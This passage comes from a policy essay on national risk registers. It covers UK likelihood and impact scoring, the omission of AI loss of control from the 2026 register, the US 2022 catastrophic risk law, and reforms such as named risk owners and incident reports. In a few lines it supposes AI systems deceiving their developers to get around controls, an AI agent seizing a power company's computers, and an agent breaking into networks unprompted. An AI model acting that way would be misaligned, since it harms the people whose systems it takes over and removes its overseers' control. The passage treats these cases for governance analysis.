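Officials then estimate the chance of this scenario. They look five years ahead for accidents and natural hazards, but two years ahead for malicious acts, because malicious threats change faster. The score is 1 for a chance below 0.2 percent, 2 for 0.2 to 1 percent, 3 for 1 to 5 percent, 4 for 5 to 25 percent and 5 for anything higher. The pandemic scores 4, so its chance over five years is 5 to 25 percent, or about 1 to 5.6 percent a year if the chance is the same every year.

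They assess impact on human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, international order and the environment. The overall score depends mainly on the most severe consequences, so a pandemic can reach the maximum of 5 through deaths and overwhelmed hospitals even if it does little to the environment. Panels of experts from inside and outside government challenge the scores. The pandemic scores 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact, which places it among the most serious entries, and planners use the scenario to decide what hospitals and businesses should prepare for.

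A five-year assessment period can understate a danger that is growing. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a disastrous loss of control of AI within 30 years. If the risk were spread evenly, the chance in the next five years would be about 1.7 percent, which scores 3. But if AI systems won't be capable enough for some years, and only a hundredth of the risk falls in the next five, the chance is 0.1 percent, which scores 1.

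The worst-case scenario also excludes "highly unlikely extremes", which sets a minimum likelihood. Suppose a department considers three possible AI accidents over five years: one with a 10 percent chance of 1 unit of harm, one with a 1 percent chance of 100 units, and one with a 0.1 percent chance of 100,000 units. If officials reject the third as too unlikely and plan for the second, they leave out about 99 percent of the expected harm. Officials set the minimum by judgement, since the likelihood scale includes events below 0.2 percent. But an older method paper held by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) required scenarios to rest on background information such as intelligence reports, datasets or historical precedent, and there is little such evidence for a speculative hazard. The impact scale also stops at 5, so a catastrophe that killed everyone would score no higher than the pandemic.

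These limits suit the register's purpose, which is to help emergency planners prepare for events they can do something about. They become a problem when officials treat the register as a list of everything that matters.

### AI in the British register

In February 2026 a member of parliament asked whether the next edition of the risk register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, replied that the government kept all the risks under review and that the 2025 register already mentioned AI as a chronic risk, but he did not promise to include the scenarios.

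The UK government published the new edition of its National Risk Register on 14 July (*National Risk Register 2026*, 2026). It adds seven risks: interference in democracy, a cyberattack on water infrastructure, a cyberattack on data infrastructure, other disruption to data infrastructure, a widespread digital failure, disruption to the criminal justice system and accidental damage to the gas network (Defence Online, 2026). Loss of control over AI is not among them, and the register still lists AI as a chronic risk.

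The UK government defines chronic risks as continuous challenges that gradually erode the economy, security or way of life, and assesses them by a separate method. Its *Chronic risks analysis* covers 26, including one on the use and capability of AI. Growing dependence on AI fits this definition well, but an AI agent taking over a power company's computers in one night would not, because that would be sudden, like the emergencies in the main register.

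Departments have to show how chronic risks could worsen the emergencies they are responsible for. One example in the 2026 guide is AI making cyberattacks faster and easier to launch. This approach covers attackers' use of AI much better than it covers AI that acts against its operators' wishes.

One argument for the government's choice is that any single score would look more precise than the evidence. The House of Lords Library says that experts have described theoretical ways of losing control of AI, but that the likelihood and impact are uncertain. Officials could publish a range instead, such as 1 to 4 for likelihood. They would also need to name an owner for the risk. When a member asked how the government coordinates its preparations for loss of control, the science minister, Kanishka Narayan, cited the AI Security Institute's research, according to Parallel Parliament. Doing that research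 doesn't necessarily make the institute responsible for preparing the country.

### The American law of 2022

The United States has tried assessing risks over a much longer period. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which Congress passed in December 2022 as part of the annual defence bill, required the homeland security secretary and the head of FEMA to assess dangers that could set back civilisation or cause human extinction. The assessment had to cover accidental and deliberate threats from emerging technology and include expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years. The law also required a strategy to protect the population in a catastrophe and an exercise to test it.

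RAND carried out the assessment for the department and published it in October 2024. It covered asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, pandemics, climate change, nuclear war and AI, and RAND concluded that the overall risk was rising. RAND considered how AI could worsen the other dangers as well as take power away from people. It had much better evidence about asteroids, whose frequency scientists can estimate from craters and telescope surveys, than about AI.

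Congress put AI on a list of catastrophes that the British method would struggle to include. But British departments are responsible for particular risks, while the American law made two officials responsible for a report and a plan, not for preventing any of the six dangers. The law also requires a new assessment only every ten years. By then AI will have changed greatly, and most of the officials who dealt with the previous assessment will have left.

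### What each remedy changes

The table uses the threshold model to compare these remedies. It shows how each would move the official's two thresholds in the earlier example, where the public wanted a warning at a 25 percent chance of danger. The sizes of the changes are invented.

| Change | Quantity affected | Threshold for a diffuse hazard | Threshold for a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reform | None | 78% | 5% |
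| Devil's-advocate post cuts the penalty for a false alarm from 1 to 0.1 | Cost of a false alarm | 26% | 0.5% |
| Penalty for a miss doubles from 19 to 38 | Penalty for a miss | 64% | 2.6% |
| Named owner raises attribution from 0.10 to 0.50 | Attribution | 41% | 5% |
| Mandatory incident reports raise the chance that harm comes to light during the official's tenure from 0.15 to 0.45 | Timing of the penalty for a miss | 54% | 5% |
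| Named owner and incident reports together | Attribution and timing | 19% | 5% |
| Scored forecasts | Perceived probability | 78% | 5% |

A protected post helps with diffuse hazards, but it would also make the official warn about a rival on almost no evidence. Harsher punishment for misses has the same drawback and does less good. Naming an owner for each hazard and requiring incident reports are more promising, because they make officials readier to warn about diffuse hazards but not about rivals. Together, these two measures could lead the official to warn about diffuse hazards on slightly less evidence than the public would want.

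The owner of a risk has to be a person rather than a department. A British department will outlast the minister and officials who ignored the risk, so an inquiry may again find that responsibility was shared and no individual was to blame. A named official with a record of advice, which successors inherit and must sign, would be easier to hold to account. The record should also note any requests for money or powers that the owner's superiors refused.

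Incident reports also help by giving officials evidence about how likely a danger is. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires the largest AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, usually within 15 days. Such incidents include a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls in a way that increases catastrophic risk. The table probably makes such rules look better than they are, since an official would suffer less for overlooking a minor incident than for overlooking a disaster.

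Scoring forecasts improves the probabilities that officials compare with the thresholds, but doesn't change the thresholds themselves. Friedman's two-minute training reduced officials' errors slightly, and regular scoring might reduce them more. Under the squared-error penalty described earlier, a moderate warning lowers an official's score only slightly if nothing happens. An official who says 20 percent loses 0.04 points, while one who says 90 percent loses 0.81. An agency would have to ask everyone the same questions, because otherwise officials would still be safest saying nothing.

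For slow hazards, the questions need to be ones that can be answered soon. An agency could ask how likely it is that, by the end of the next year, an AI agent will break into another organisation's network without being told to. Good scores on such questions don't prove that someone can foresee a catastrophe in 2045, but they show whose judgement deserves more attention.

All these changes affect the people who give warnings more than the leaders who receive them. An agency could require any senior official who rejects a devil's advocate's warning to answer it in writing within a week, and could keep the answer on file. That would make the rejection easier to trace to the person with the power to act. Under this rule, Israel's leaders might still have written in September 2023 that Hamas was deterred, but each leader's signed answer would have been on record.
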